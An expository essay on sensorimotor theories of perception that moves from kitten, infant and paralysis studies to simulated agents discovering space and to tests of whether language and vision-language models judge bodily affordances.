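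Human babies also need several weeks of crawling before they avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph (2013) used a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 cm. Experienced crawlers refused drops that were too high for them, while babies of the same age who had only recently begun to walk went over the edge. The new walkers were old enough to see the drop as well as the crawlers did, but they had yet to learn which drops they could manage on foot. This result fits both Prinz's reading of the kittens and the selection claim, that the available actions determine which distinctions matter.

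A learner may need something more specific than control over its own movement. In 1964 Held and H. Mikaelian gave adults prisms that displaced the scene. Those who walked around adapted, but those who propelled themselves in a wheelchair did not, even though they chose every turn. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the same activity being corrected.

### Seeing while paralysed

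The kittens and babies bear on the learning claim, while paralysis bears on the capacity claim, that perceiving itself requires an ability to act. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him with curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, and he reported afterwards that he had been fully conscious throughout. Loughlin, in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*, recounts a case that the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa used in 2007, of a 74-year-old woman who was awake but paralysed during abdominal surgery. She later remembered the pain of the incision, the surgeon remarking that it was difficult to remove all the tumours, and somebody walking around her.

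These reports mainly concern hearing and touch. John Stevens and colleagues studied vision in *Paralysis of the Awake Human: Visual Perceptions* (1976). Their paralysed observers could still see without moving their eyes, but when they tried to look to one side, the scene seemed to shift. The command to move therefore affected what they saw, even though their eyes stayed still.

Motor commands can also affect perception in people who are not paralysed. Mark Wexler (2003) showed people moving patterns that fitted more than one arrangement in depth. People who moved their own heads saw a different arrangement from people moved by an experimenter, even though the same patterns reached their eyes. A film of such a pattern contains no motor commands, so a model that learns from it has to resolve the ambiguity some other way or leave it unresolved.

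Noë describes perception as a skilful activity of the whole animal, which seems to imply that a person who cannot act cannot perceive. Aizawa (2019), in *Is perceiving bodily action?*, argues that paralysis strongly challenges the claim that perceiving is bodily action. He also denies that research on eye movements supports the claim. Prinz lists many conditions that impair movement but leave perception intact, including spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles and the wasting of the motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease.

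Most of these people could move for years before they lost the ability, and the usual reply on Noë's behalf depends on this. Loughlin takes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro a distinction between two readings of the sensorimotor theory. The strong reading requires a perceiver to be moving now, while the weak reading requires only that they have moved in the past and so learned how movement changes sensation. Someone under curare still has this know-how but can't use it, as a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play. Paralysis is therefore strong evidence against the strong reading but hardly any evidence against the weak one.

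Prinz's list includes a case that is harder for the weak reading to explain. Infants with muscle atrophy have had little chance to acquire the know-how, but James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer (2002) found that they understood space no worse than other children. They still moved their eyes, though, so they could have learned how an image changes when the eye turns. No child can be raised without some control over what it sees, and a network trained on recordings has less control over its input than any of these patients.

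Aizawa and Fred Adams also dispute the cases that Noë calls experiential blindness, in which people supposedly have working senses but cannot interpret the input. They argue that these people have ordinary sensory deficits. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) accepts that the objection exposes limits in Noë's theory but maintains that perception and action depend on each other.

### Causes and constituents

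The theory can explain how paralysed people perceive if it requires only know-how, not actual movement, but it still faces an objection from the philosopher Ned Block. Block argued in 2005 that experience might depend causally on movement without movement being part of the experience. Prinz compares this to a lamp with a motion sensor, which shines only when something moves, although its light does not consist of movement. He uses the same reasoning to answer an argument from Noë. Images that researchers hold fixed on the retina fade after a while, which Noë takes to show that seeing requires movement. Prinz replies that the fading shows at most that movement keeps the visual system working.

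The philosopher Andy Clark applied the distinction to learning. Blind people can learn to locate objects with a camera that drives an array of vibrators on their skin, if they practise moving with the device. Clark suggests that practice may tune the brain, and that the tuned brain is then enough for the experience. Loughlin admits that the weak reading is compatible with this. If know-how can go unused while a person sees, the sensorimotor theorist has to explain why it is part of seeing and not just part of how the person became able to see.

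The same difficulty arises for passive training. Suppose walking leaves a kitten's brain in a state that is enough for seeing depth. If something else, such as watching toy cars, could produce the same state, the kitten would see depth then too. A defender of the weak reading could reply that only movement can produce such a state, but that is a claim about learning that experiments would have to settle.

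Loughlin prefers to give up know-how as well. Following the philosopher Daniel Hutto, he proposes that facts about a perceiver's body and its interactions with the world constitute perceptual experience, whether or not the perceiver knows anything about them. A paralysed person still has a body, so they can still perceive. This avoids the objection about unused knowledge, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a network will learn. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to the same pictures, but Hutto's view could treat them differently if only one was installed in a robot.

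In O'Regan and Block's *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (2012), Block raises a further problem. If laws linking movement to sensation determine what an experience is like, which laws count? He cites an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy in which people reached for rectangular blocks between 5 and 70 degrees away from their line of sight. They adjusted the opening between finger and thumb about as accurately at 70 degrees as at 5, but their conscious ability to tell the blocks apart was about ten times worse. Vision can therefore guide a hand accurately towards something that a person barely sees, which is the reverse of what Prinz proposes for the passive kittens.

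O'Regan replied that being able to grasp a block at the edge of vision is part of what seeing it there is like. For him, every law to which the brain is tuned counts, as long as it affects the organism's behaviour. A network trained only to predict has no behaviour apart from its predictions, so by O'Regan's criterion a law about how an image changes with movement would count for the network only if it altered those predictions.

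### People born without hands

People born without hands can see and act, but there are many actions they have only ever watched. Some psychologists have argued that we understand another person's action by simulating it with our own motor system. If so, people born without hands should be worse than other people at understanding what hands do.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016). They compared five people born with absent or severely shortened arms with people who had typical arms. In eight experiments, participants had to perceive, anticipate, interpret or remember arm and hand actions. The five did as well as the others, despite some variation between individuals. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, but only when the arm could comfortably reach the position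 ahead. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign that people simulate the movement with their own bodies. The five could not have learned an elbow's limits from their own bodies, so their knowledge of those limits must have been innate or come from watching other people.

Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) looked for a similar effect in the brain in *Sensorimotor-Independent Development of Hands and Tools Selectivity in the Visual Cortex*. Hands and tools look quite different, but in most people part of the visual cortex responds selectively to pictures of both, probably because people use them together. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan five people who were born without hands and used tools with their feet. Four of the five had the usual area of overlap between hands and tools. This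 area's connections with the rest of the brain were largely similar to those in people with hands.

This result shows how the brain groups things, not just that it contains the information. If each person's own actions determined the grouping, the brains of people who hold tools with their feet should group tools with feet. The overlap between tools and hands does not rule out another between tools and feet, but it shows that a grouping suited to human hands can exist in someone who has never had any. The study had only five participants, one of whom lacked the overlap, so it cannot show how common this is. The participants had also used tools all their lives and had often seen other people use them by hand, so they were passive only in the sense that they had never used hands themselves.

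### From brains to networks

The passive kitten probably had a harder task than a passively trained network, because it may have learned to disregard its own leg commands. It kept moving its legs, but in terms of the law S = g(f(M), E), its leg commands M had no consistent effect on its visual input S. Hein, Held and Gower found that kittens that had been passengers later needed more hours of active walking to learn to stretch out their legs towards a surface than kittens that had always walked. Training on film involves no motor commands, so a network trained this way will not have learned to disregard them when an engineer connects it to a motor.

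The training program adjusts a network's weights however dull the recordings are, so learning does not depend on alertness. But a network can process every frame and still discard information a body would need, as the network with room for one number discarded the height of the sill. The toy cars gave Walk's kittens a reason to follow things through space. The equivalent for a network would be different recordings or a different prediction task.

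Prinz's distinction between seeing a drop and knowing what to do about it also applies to networks. A probe might read the depth of a drop from a network's activity even though the network steers a robot over the edge on its first attempt. If the robot then learned to stop after very little practice, this would suggest the network already contained most of what it needed. To check this, a researcher would have to give the same practice to a network with random weights.

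The closest comparison for the carried kittens is with kittens raised in complete darkness. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that kittens kept in the dark until they were 27 days old showed no preference for the shallow side at first and caught up after about a week of light. Held and Hein's carried kittens caught up within two days of moving freely, so they may have learned something useful in the gondola. But they were also several weeks older, which alone might explain their faster recovery.

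Some animals need almost no experience to avoid a drop. Chicks, lambs and kids less than a day old would not cross to the deep side, and Simply Psychology reports that they froze when an experimenter placed them there. Natural selection may have built in this response, since animals that walked off cliffs left fewer descendants. Striem-Amit and colleagues similarly attribute the overlap between hands and tools largely to inherited connections in the brain. If they are right, a person born without hands may group tools with hands partly because their ancestors had hands.

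A newly initialised network has no such ancestors. Its designers may build in some general structure, such as applying the same calculation to every part of an image, but its weights start out random and contain nothing about hands or cliffs. We therefore cannot conclude from people born without hands that a network would acquire the same grouping from watching alone, nor from the kittens that it would fail, because their 30 hours inside a striped drum is very little experience compared with the film available to a modern network.

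## Simulated agents that do not know their own sensors and effectors

O'Regan and Noë imagine a team of engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled submarine when a sea monster mixes up the connections in the cable. The screens and dials stop making sense, and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers are now in much the same position as a new network that has just been connected to a body. They can still press a button and see what changes on the panel. O'Regan and Noë argue that the engineers should be able to work out from the pattern of changes which buttons move the submarine, which lights belong to sensors on its outside and which to sensors on its tentacles.

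In a commentary published with their paper, the psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed a similar test on people, using goggles that scramble the whole visual scene. The wearers would see only noise at first. If the theory is right, they should learn to see again as easily as people adapt to goggles that turn the scene upside down. Scrambling the signals of a simulated body is easier, and a simulation can also include effectors that no animal has.

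### Twenty-nine sensors and two motor signals

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, simulated a robot in a room 6 m by 4 m. The program that controlled it received 29 numbers and sent out two, with no information about what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the inputs came from sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object in different directions, although one was defective and always gave the same reading. The other five were a battery gauge and a four-part compass. The two outputs set the speeds of a left and a right tread.

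The program began by moving at random and sorting its sensors into groups. Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so their readings tend to be similar. For each pair of sensors, the program calculated the average difference between their readings over time. If one sensor reads 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 at three moments and its neighbour reads 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, the average difference is about 0.03. A sensor on the far side of the robot might read 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20, which gives an average difference of 0.40 from the first. The program also checked whether two sensors' readings spent similar shares of the time in each part of their range. It used these comparisons to build a description of how the sensors were laid out.

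The program then looked for one control signal for each way the robot could move, such as driving forward or turning on the spot. It generated candidate features from the sensor readings, kept the ones it could learn to control, and used them as variables to describe where the robot was. It should reject the battery's voltage, which falls slowly whatever the robot does. This is a small example of the selection claim, because the robot's actions determine which features the program keeps.

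Sorting the sensors, however, uses only their readings, so a recording made while someone else drove the robot would work just as well. The test of control also needs the motor signals.

Pierce and Kuipers made the problem easier by giving the program sophisticated statistical methods and noiseless sensors, and by keeping everything in the room still except the robot. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 work as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

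### Changes that movement can cancel

The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that we learn about space through changes that we can cancel by moving. If a red ball moves a metre away, we can restore the original view by walking a metre towards it. But if the ball turns blue, we can't make it look red again by moving.

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal turned this idea into a calculation in *Is there something out there?* (2003). The agent first makes small movements while its surroundings stay still, and counts the independent ways in which its sensory input changes. A change is independent if no combination of the others, added together and scaled up or down, can reproduce it. Call this number p. The agent then keeps still while the surroundings change, and counts again to get e. When both the agent and its surroundings change, the count is b. The number of independent changes that either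 the agent or its surroundings could produce is

p + e − b.

The formula works because p + e counts the shared changes twice, while b counts them once. It applies to small changes, where the effects of the agent and the surroundings add together.

For example, suppose an eye and the rigid scene it faces can each move in two directions on a plane and rotate, so p = 3 and e = 3. What the eye receives depends only on its position relative to the scene, so moving both produces no inputs that moving one alone couldn't, and b = 3. The result is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3.

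This is the number of independent rigid movements, which is one more than the two dimensions of the plane. A space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2 such movements, or 3 in a plane and 6 in ordinary space. The eye also needs enough sensors. An eye with a single light-sensitive cell could register only one changing number, so p, e and b would all be 1.

### A rat's head with unknown senses

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, tested the method on a simulated rat's head with sight, hearing and touch. Each eye had 40 light-sensitive cells, each ear had one loudness sensor, and each side of the jaw had four whiskers. The program received these 90 signals as 300 numbers, each a random mixture of the 90. It also sent out 300 numbers, which the simulation mixed at random into 16 controls. Six of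 these set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had five more, three for its direction and one each for the pupil and the eyelids. The surroundings were nine light sources that could move in three dimensions.

With the lights still, the program found 14 independent changes instead of 16, because a pupil and its eyelids both alter only the total light entering the eye. With the head still, it found 27, three for each light. To get b, it combined these two sets of changes instead of measuring again with everything moving. Only 35 of the 41 changes were independent, which gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the right number for three-dimensional space.

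The program also found motor commands that produced these six changes. Random commands had jerked the head while the eyes rolled and the lids opened and closed, but the new commands moved the head as a rigid whole. Each movement was an arbitrary mixture of shifting and turning, and Philipona and colleagues had not yet completed the calculation to separate the two.

The scrambling did no harm because the method relies on which situations give the same input, whatever that input is. A light meter near a single lamp gives equal readings at equal distances from it, whether it reports in volts or in some unknown code. Philipona and colleagues proved that this pattern of equal inputs stays the same under any recoding that loses no information. O'Regan and Noë had made the same point about straight lines. An agent can therefore discover the structure of the space around it without knowing what kind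 of sensor its signals come from.

### An effector that adds a dimension

The calculation also shows what happens when an agent has an unusual effector. Suppose a lamp of varying brightness lights the scene in front of the eye in the plane, and the eye can also adjust its gain, the factor by which it multiplies the light it receives. If the lamp fades to half its brightness, doubling the gain restores the original input.

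| The eye can | The scene can | p | e | b | p + e − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move and turn | move and turn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| move and turn | move, turn and change brightness | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| move, turn and change gain | move and turn | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| move, turn and change gain | move, turn and change brightness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| move only | move and turn | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Neither a varying lamp nor an adjustable gain changes the result on its own, but together they add one to it, because the agent can then cancel a change in brightness just as it cancels a change in position. For an agent that relies on this calculation, a dim scene differs from a bright one in the same way that a scene to the left differs from one to the right. If an engineer disables the gain control, brightness becomes a property of the scene again, like colour. The distinction between a thing's position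 and its other properties therefore depends on the agent's effectors.

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, reached the same conclusion in a thought experiment. They describe brightness as an extra "spatial" dimension for such an agent, which they consider incorrect from the outside but useful to the agent. They also discuss the opposite case, an agent that lacks a movement. An arm that moves only in a plane would register an object's approach as a change in the object itself. They compare this to how people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a solid that keeps changing shape.

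The simulated rat could already adjust its pupils, but the lights around it never varied in brightness. If they had brightened and dimmed together, e would have been 28. Opening both pupils would have cancelled the dimming, so b would have stayed at 35 and the result would have been 7. No ordinary space allows exactly four or seven rigid movements, so someone who saw only the result could tell that something other than ordinary movement had contributed to it.

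### Moving through pitch

The calculation gives the number of changes that an agent can cancel, but not the distance between two places. Terekhov and O'Regan addressed this in *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2014), with a simulated agent that uses a muscle to slide a light sensor along a line. The agent receives a reading from the muscle, but equal changes in the reading do not correspond to equal distances.

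Suppose the muscle reading is the square of the sensor's position, and the whole scene then shifts by 0.2. The sensor now detects at position 0.5 what it used to detect at 0.3, and at 0.7 what it used to detect at 0.5. The agent has no access to positions, but it can record that the input it used to get at a muscle reading of 0.09 now comes at 0.25, and that the input from 0.25 now comes at 0.49. The same shift gives the same pairs of readings in a scene with entirely different lights. The agent can therefore correct the distortion by treating the step from 0.09 to 0.25 as equal to the step from 0.25 to 0.49, although the second is 50% larger in the muscle readings.

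Terekhov and O'Regan moved their agent to a random new place 191 times and had it record such pairs. When they used the pairs to rescale the muscle reading, the result closely matched the sensor's true position. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), they extended the method to an agent in two dimensions, which could recognise the same displacement whether a circle, a square, a triangle or a star had moved.

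This also works without actual space. The 2016 paper describes an agent that lives in a world of continuous musical notes. Its only sensor is a hair cell that vibrates most strongly at one frequency, and its only action is to stiffen or relax the cell, which changes that frequency. If a chord of 200, 250 and 300 hertz rises to 240, 300 and 360 hertz, the agent can restore its earlier responses by raising the cell's frequency by the same factor. It would therefore treat the two chords as one object in two places. Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that music would be to this agent rather like a silent film, with objects that appear, move around and disappear.

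This is the clearest example so far of an effector unlike any human limb producing an unfamiliar kind of space. But the agent's grouping of chords is quite familiar, because people also recognise a tune in a different key, although they cannot retune the hair cells in their ears. A listener could learn to do this from the music alone if tunes often recurred in new keys, so finding that a model groups transposed chords together would not show that it had learned from an effector. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent also needs to hear chords followed by transposed versions of themselves, which is why they imagine it listening to piano exercises.

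### Space as a by-product of prediction

The methods described so far were designed to find space. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz asked whether a network would find space while learning only to predict sensory input. They used two simulated worlds. In one, a sensor moved over a grid, and when it left one side it re-entered from the opposite side. In the other, an arm with three segments moved a camera around a room full of random objects. In both, three motor settings determined the sensor's position in two dimensions, so different combinations of settings could put the sensor in the same place.

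The first part of the network turned each motor setting into a code of three numbers. The second part received the codes for the present and next settings, along with the present sensory input, and predicted the next input. The penalty was the squared error of the prediction and included no term for space. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz then checked whether settings that placed the sensor at nearby positions received similar codes. This tests how the network groups its motor settings, not just whether information about position is present.

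They compared three ways of collecting the data, with 50 runs of each in both worlds:

- The surroundings moved at random between the two sensory inputs in each pair.
- The surroundings never moved.
- The surroundings stayed still within each pair but moved between pairs.

On the grid, the network predicted badly and its codes were arbitrary when the surroundings moved within each pair. When the surroundings never moved, it predicted well and gave neighbouring positions neighbouring codes. After the researchers corrected for any uniform stretching or slanting of the codes, distances between codes matched real distances well only when the surroundings moved between pairs.

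Moving the surroundings between pairs helps because the same views recur at different motor settings. Suppose the camera sees a lamp from position 1 and a chair from position 2. After the room shifts three units, it sees the lamp from 4 and the chair from 5. If the code changes by the same amount from 1 to 2 as from 4 to 5, the network can use one rule for both predictions.

The results for the arm were similar, with two exceptions. Even when the room moved within each pair, the network learned a rough layout, because the walls limited what the camera could see from each position. For example, the camera never saw the far left of the room when the arm was stretched to the right. When the room never moved, the network confused some distant places that looked alike, but moving the room between pairs prevented this confusion.

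Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compare the data in which everything moved at once to what a passive learner usually gets. The comparison fits shuffled photographs better than film, because a filmed room normally stays still from one frame to the next. The pairs with moving surroundings also resemble what the carried kittens experienced, because the network received motor settings that did not reliably predict what came next.

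But in every condition the settings were random, and the network's predictions did not affect which setting came next. A recording of another arm of the same design making the same random movements would have trained it equally well. The network therefore learned spatial structure without choosing any action, which counts against the learning claim in its strict form. Terekhov and O'Regan cite the carried kittens as evidence that an agent's own actions are crucial for discovering space, but in this experiment a record of movements with consistent effects was enough.

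### Learning without the motor signals

Many recordings leave out the movements. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2015), by Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, shows what is lost, using a simple agent with two light sensors that slides along a line among five lamps. As the agent moves, the two sensors' readings, plotted against each other, trace a curve. From the curve alone, a learner could tell that the agent moves in only one way and which readings come from neighbouring places. If the lamps are rearranged, the same movement traces a completely different curve, and the readings don't indicate which points on the two curves come from the same position.

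Motor signals provide the match. Suppose two motors move the sensors, and the sensors' position is the sum of the motors' settings. Settings of 0.1 and 0.3 then put the sensors in the same place as settings of 0.2 and 0.2. For any arrangement of the lamps, the readings from one pair of settings match those from the other, so the agent can use the two pairs to define a place that does not depend on what is there.

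A learner without motor signals might still be able to calculate p + e − b from a set of films that all start from the same view, if it knows in which films only the camera moves, in which only the scene changes, and in which both do. It could measure p, e and b from the pictures because the calculation depends on how the input changes, not on which commands changed it. The learner would find the right number of rigid movements without being able to make any of them.

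Without those labels, it can measure only b. In the table above, b is 4 in three rows, but the result is 4 in only one of them. Unlabelled film therefore can't show whether whoever held the camera could have cancelled a change in brightness. Any change that movement can cancel raises this problem, because it looks the same whether the agent or the world produced it. Models that infer latent actions (codes for what changed between two video frames) face the same ambiguity.

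Recordings can also hide an effector completely. Suppose a camera adjusts its exposure to keep its pictures equally bright as the lamp fades. The recording then shows no change in brightness, and a learner trained on it finds three kinds of change instead of four. The same exposure control would add a dimension for an agent that operated it.

Terekhov and O'Regan allow that an agent may be able to reconstruct space without acting if it knows in advance that space exists. A designer could give a network this knowledge, for instance by building in the geometry of cameras. The network would then recover the kind of space its designer had in mind. That space would include pitch or brightness only if the designer had thought to treat them as dimensions.

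### Which differences between bodies matter

The results of these calculations did not depend on most details of the body. The philosophers Clark and Toribio objected in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (2001) that O'Regan and Noë's theory seems to make too many of these details matter to experience. If experience depends on exactly how an image shifts when the eye moves, any small difference in sensing or moving should change experience. They imagined a creature whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Its experiences might come more quickly, but Clark and Toribio saw no reason to assume they would seem any different. They challenged O'Regan and Noë either to refute the charge of chauvinism or to show that every such difference changes experience.

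Nobody can settle this by measuring a network, but it is easier to answer the similar question of which differences between two bodies should lead them to categorize things differently.

Recoding the sensors should make no difference, as Philipona and colleagues' proof implies for space. Extra joints that lead to the same places should make no difference either, since Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network gave similar codes to different motor settings that put the sensor in one position. The ability to turn the eyes separately from the head also makes no difference. If the simulated rat's eyes had been fixed in its head, p would have fallen from 14 to 8 and b from 35 to 29, and the result would still have been 8 + 27 − 29 = 6. An effector affects this result only if it lets the agent cancel a kind of change it could not cancel before.

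That criterion is too narrow for affordances. Two wheeled robots that differ only in width can cancel exactly the same changes, so they live in the same kind of space. But if one is 0.3 m wide and the other 0.5 m, only the narrower one fits through a 0.35 m gap. Bisimulation distinguishes the two because moving forward has different results for them. Two models can therefore be identical on a measure of spatial structure even though they should group doorways differently to suit the bodies they control.

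Whether faster eyes matter depends on the task. They don't matter to a robot crossing an empty room, because its actions lead to the same results with or without them. Clark and Toribio also mention a robot that plays ping-pong. Faster eyes might let that robot return more balls, which would move the boundary between the balls it can return and those it can't.

Bisimulation can also be chauvinistic in Clark and Toribio's sense. For example, it separated the opening that a person walks straight through from the one they pass sideways. Clark and Toribio suspect that the laws that matter most for conscious vision are those used in memory, planning and reasoning. Defining affordances by intents similarly limits which differences matter for categories. If the intent is to reach the far side, and we group openings by whether any action achieves it, the two openings belong together.

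The test of changing the body and retraining the model therefore needs a control, a change that should not affect how the model groups things. Recoding the robot's sensors should leave the groups unchanged, while widening the robot should move the narrow gap into the group of openings the robot can't use. If both changes rearrange the groups, the model is probably sensitive to details of its input unrelated to what the body can do.

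## Language and vision-language models judging what a body can do

A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has no body to alter, but a researcher can ask it what a person could do with an object and then what a small robot could do with it. If the model groups objects by what the body in question can do, its answers should change only where the two bodies differ. Most studies have asked only about human bodies, so they test whether a model agrees with people but not whether its categories would change with the body.

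### A boundary near the size of a person

In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Xinran Feng and colleagues showed 528 people in China pictures of everyday objects, nine at a time, and asked which objects allowed a certain action, such as sitting or grasping. The analysis covered 14 actions and 24 objects with diagonals from 14 cm to 76 m.

Each object had a profile of 14 percentages, one for each action, and Feng and colleagues compared objects by correlating their profiles. In an invented example with only three actions, the percentages for grasping, throwing and sitting might be 88, 60 and 2 for a hammer, 90, 40 and 5 for a kettle, and 5, 5 and 95 for a sofa. The hammer's profile then correlates at 0.96 with the kettle's and −0.95 with the sofa's.

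The researchers sorted the real objects into groups by size and compared each group with the next one up. Similarity fell to about zero between objects averaging 77 cm and objects averaging 146 cm, but was above 0.45 between neighbouring groups on either side of that gap. The smaller objects mostly allowed hand actions, such as grasping and throwing, while the larger ones allowed whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing.

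Another 100 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. When people imagined being cat-sized, the drop in similarity moved down to just below the 77 cm group. When they imagined being elephant-sized, similarity fell among much larger objects, but the two relevant comparisons gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

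Feng and colleagues then gave the task to four language models 20 times each, using the objects' names instead of pictures. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, had their lowest similarity in the same place as people, but the dip was shallower. It was statistically significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) and just short of significant for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no significant dip. Even for GPT-4, the evidence that similarity falls at human size is stronger than the evidence that it rises again among larger objects.

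When the researchers asked GPT-4 how large a body built for it would be, it answered 167.6 cm, about the height of an average adult. They suggest that a "virtual body schema" may have formed in the ChatGPT models. A simpler explanation is that most text about bodies concerns adults of roughly that height, so GPT-4 would be likely to give this answer whether or not it affected how the model sorted sofas and hammers.

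The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments with the article and rated the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that descriptions of actions mostly concern typical human behaviour, so the models' boundary may just reflect the statistics of text. The objection weakens the models as independent evidence that affordances have a boundary at body size. It is consistent with the idea that a model can acquire a human category from text, because the model would learn the category from those statistics.

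Another reviewer raised problems that apply to both people and models. The study used few objects and actions, and size correlates with other properties that might explain the drop. The cat and elephant conditions also used different people, so the reviewer rejected the claim that body size causes the boundary to move. The choice of actions may also matter, because Feng and colleagues chose actions ranging from movements of a hand or foot to movements of the whole body, and such a range is likely to separate hammers from sofas. If the actions had been painting, photographing and selling, the hammer and the sofa might have had nearly the same profile.

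The cat condition partly addresses this worry for people, because the drop moved even though the list stayed the same. But Feng and colleagues reported results for imagined bodies only for people. GPT-4's boundary lies where a human's should, but the study did not test whether it would move for a different body, as the boundary of an action-relative category must.

### What text leaves out

Psychologists asked whether text contains affordances long before ChatGPT. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and D. A. Robertson wrote 18 short stories in which a character puts an object to some use. In one, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. They chose the objects so that the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the story according to a statistical method of the time, which compares words by the texts they occur in. People still found the shirt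 much more sensible. Glenberg and Robertson took this as evidence that understanding language requires more than word statistics.

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with neural networks. They measured each network's surprisal at the object in the story. Surprisal is the training penalty −log p with a base-2 logarithm, so it is higher for less likely objects. For BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, surprisal did not differ reliably between objects that would work and objects that would not. The far larger GPT-3 had higher surprisal for objects that would not work.

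The researchers also had 123 students rate the stories. Whether the object would work explained 34% of the variation in these ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. The size of that gap is mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 dates from 2020. However, the version they used had learned only by predicting text, without later training on its own answers, so it is cleaner evidence about passive training than the ChatGPT models are.

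Cameron Jones and colleagues didn't conclude that a model needs a body. They point out that the networks might instead have lacked, for example, a capacity for deliberate reasoning. They also mention a 2012 study by Brendan Johns and Michael Jones that reproduced the human pattern on the same stories by combining word statistics with people's ratings of how things look and feel. That result suggests that the missing information was perceptual and that other people could supply it.

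Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such gaps across about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured things like how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with a part of the body, such as how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings.

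They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six of the sense and action comparisons with no evidence of a shortfall were GPT-4's. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.9 for how good or bad a word is, but at only 0.58 for the foot and leg. GPT-3.5's correlation for the foot and leg was 0.38.

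Single scales can miss how words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles than like roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the distances between words using all the scales of one kind together. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was about 0.2 lower for actions than for the senses. For the two Google models, agreement was about equally low for both, so the evidence that actions are hardest for language models comes mostly from one company's models.

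Models that had learned from images as well as text agreed better with people on scales related to vision. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes language models as a powerful tool for separating the contributions of language and sensory experience to concepts. But comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does not separate them cleanly, because OpenAI published little about how the two models differ, and improvements other than training on images could also have improved GPT-4's ratings.

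These ratings concern human bodies. A model that does badly on them has incomplete information about how people use their feet. Its poor performance does not show that it groups words by some other body's actions, since it might not group them by bodily actions at all.

The gap also shrinks when people supply the information directly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of a few thousand words. Its agreement with people about how English words relate to one another rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on actions, from 0.11 to 0.35. This counts against the idea that only a body can provide such knowledge. But a version trained on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form improved very little at giving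 ratings, so what the models learned depended partly on the format of the training.

A study that looks only at a model's answers can also underestimate the information the model contains. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But when the researchers broke down the internal activity of Google's Gemma models into recurring patterns, they found patterns related to the senses, inner states and social life.

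### Where to sit in a photograph

Pictures could supply some of what people leave out of their writing. Vision-language models learn from both images and text and can answer questions about pictures. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of these models with 2,043 people on 40 photographs that no model could have seen in training. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances. Participants listed what one might do in the scene, told an imaginary blind person how to walk through it, and described where they could sit to rest.

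Such questions have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from people's. A separate network turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings received similar lists. The score was

(d − L) / (U − L),

where d is the median distance between the model's answers and people's. L is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average of other people's answers about the same picture, and U is a large distance between answers about different pictures. If L is 0.3, U is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as another person's would be, and a score of 1 means that the model might as well have described a different picture.

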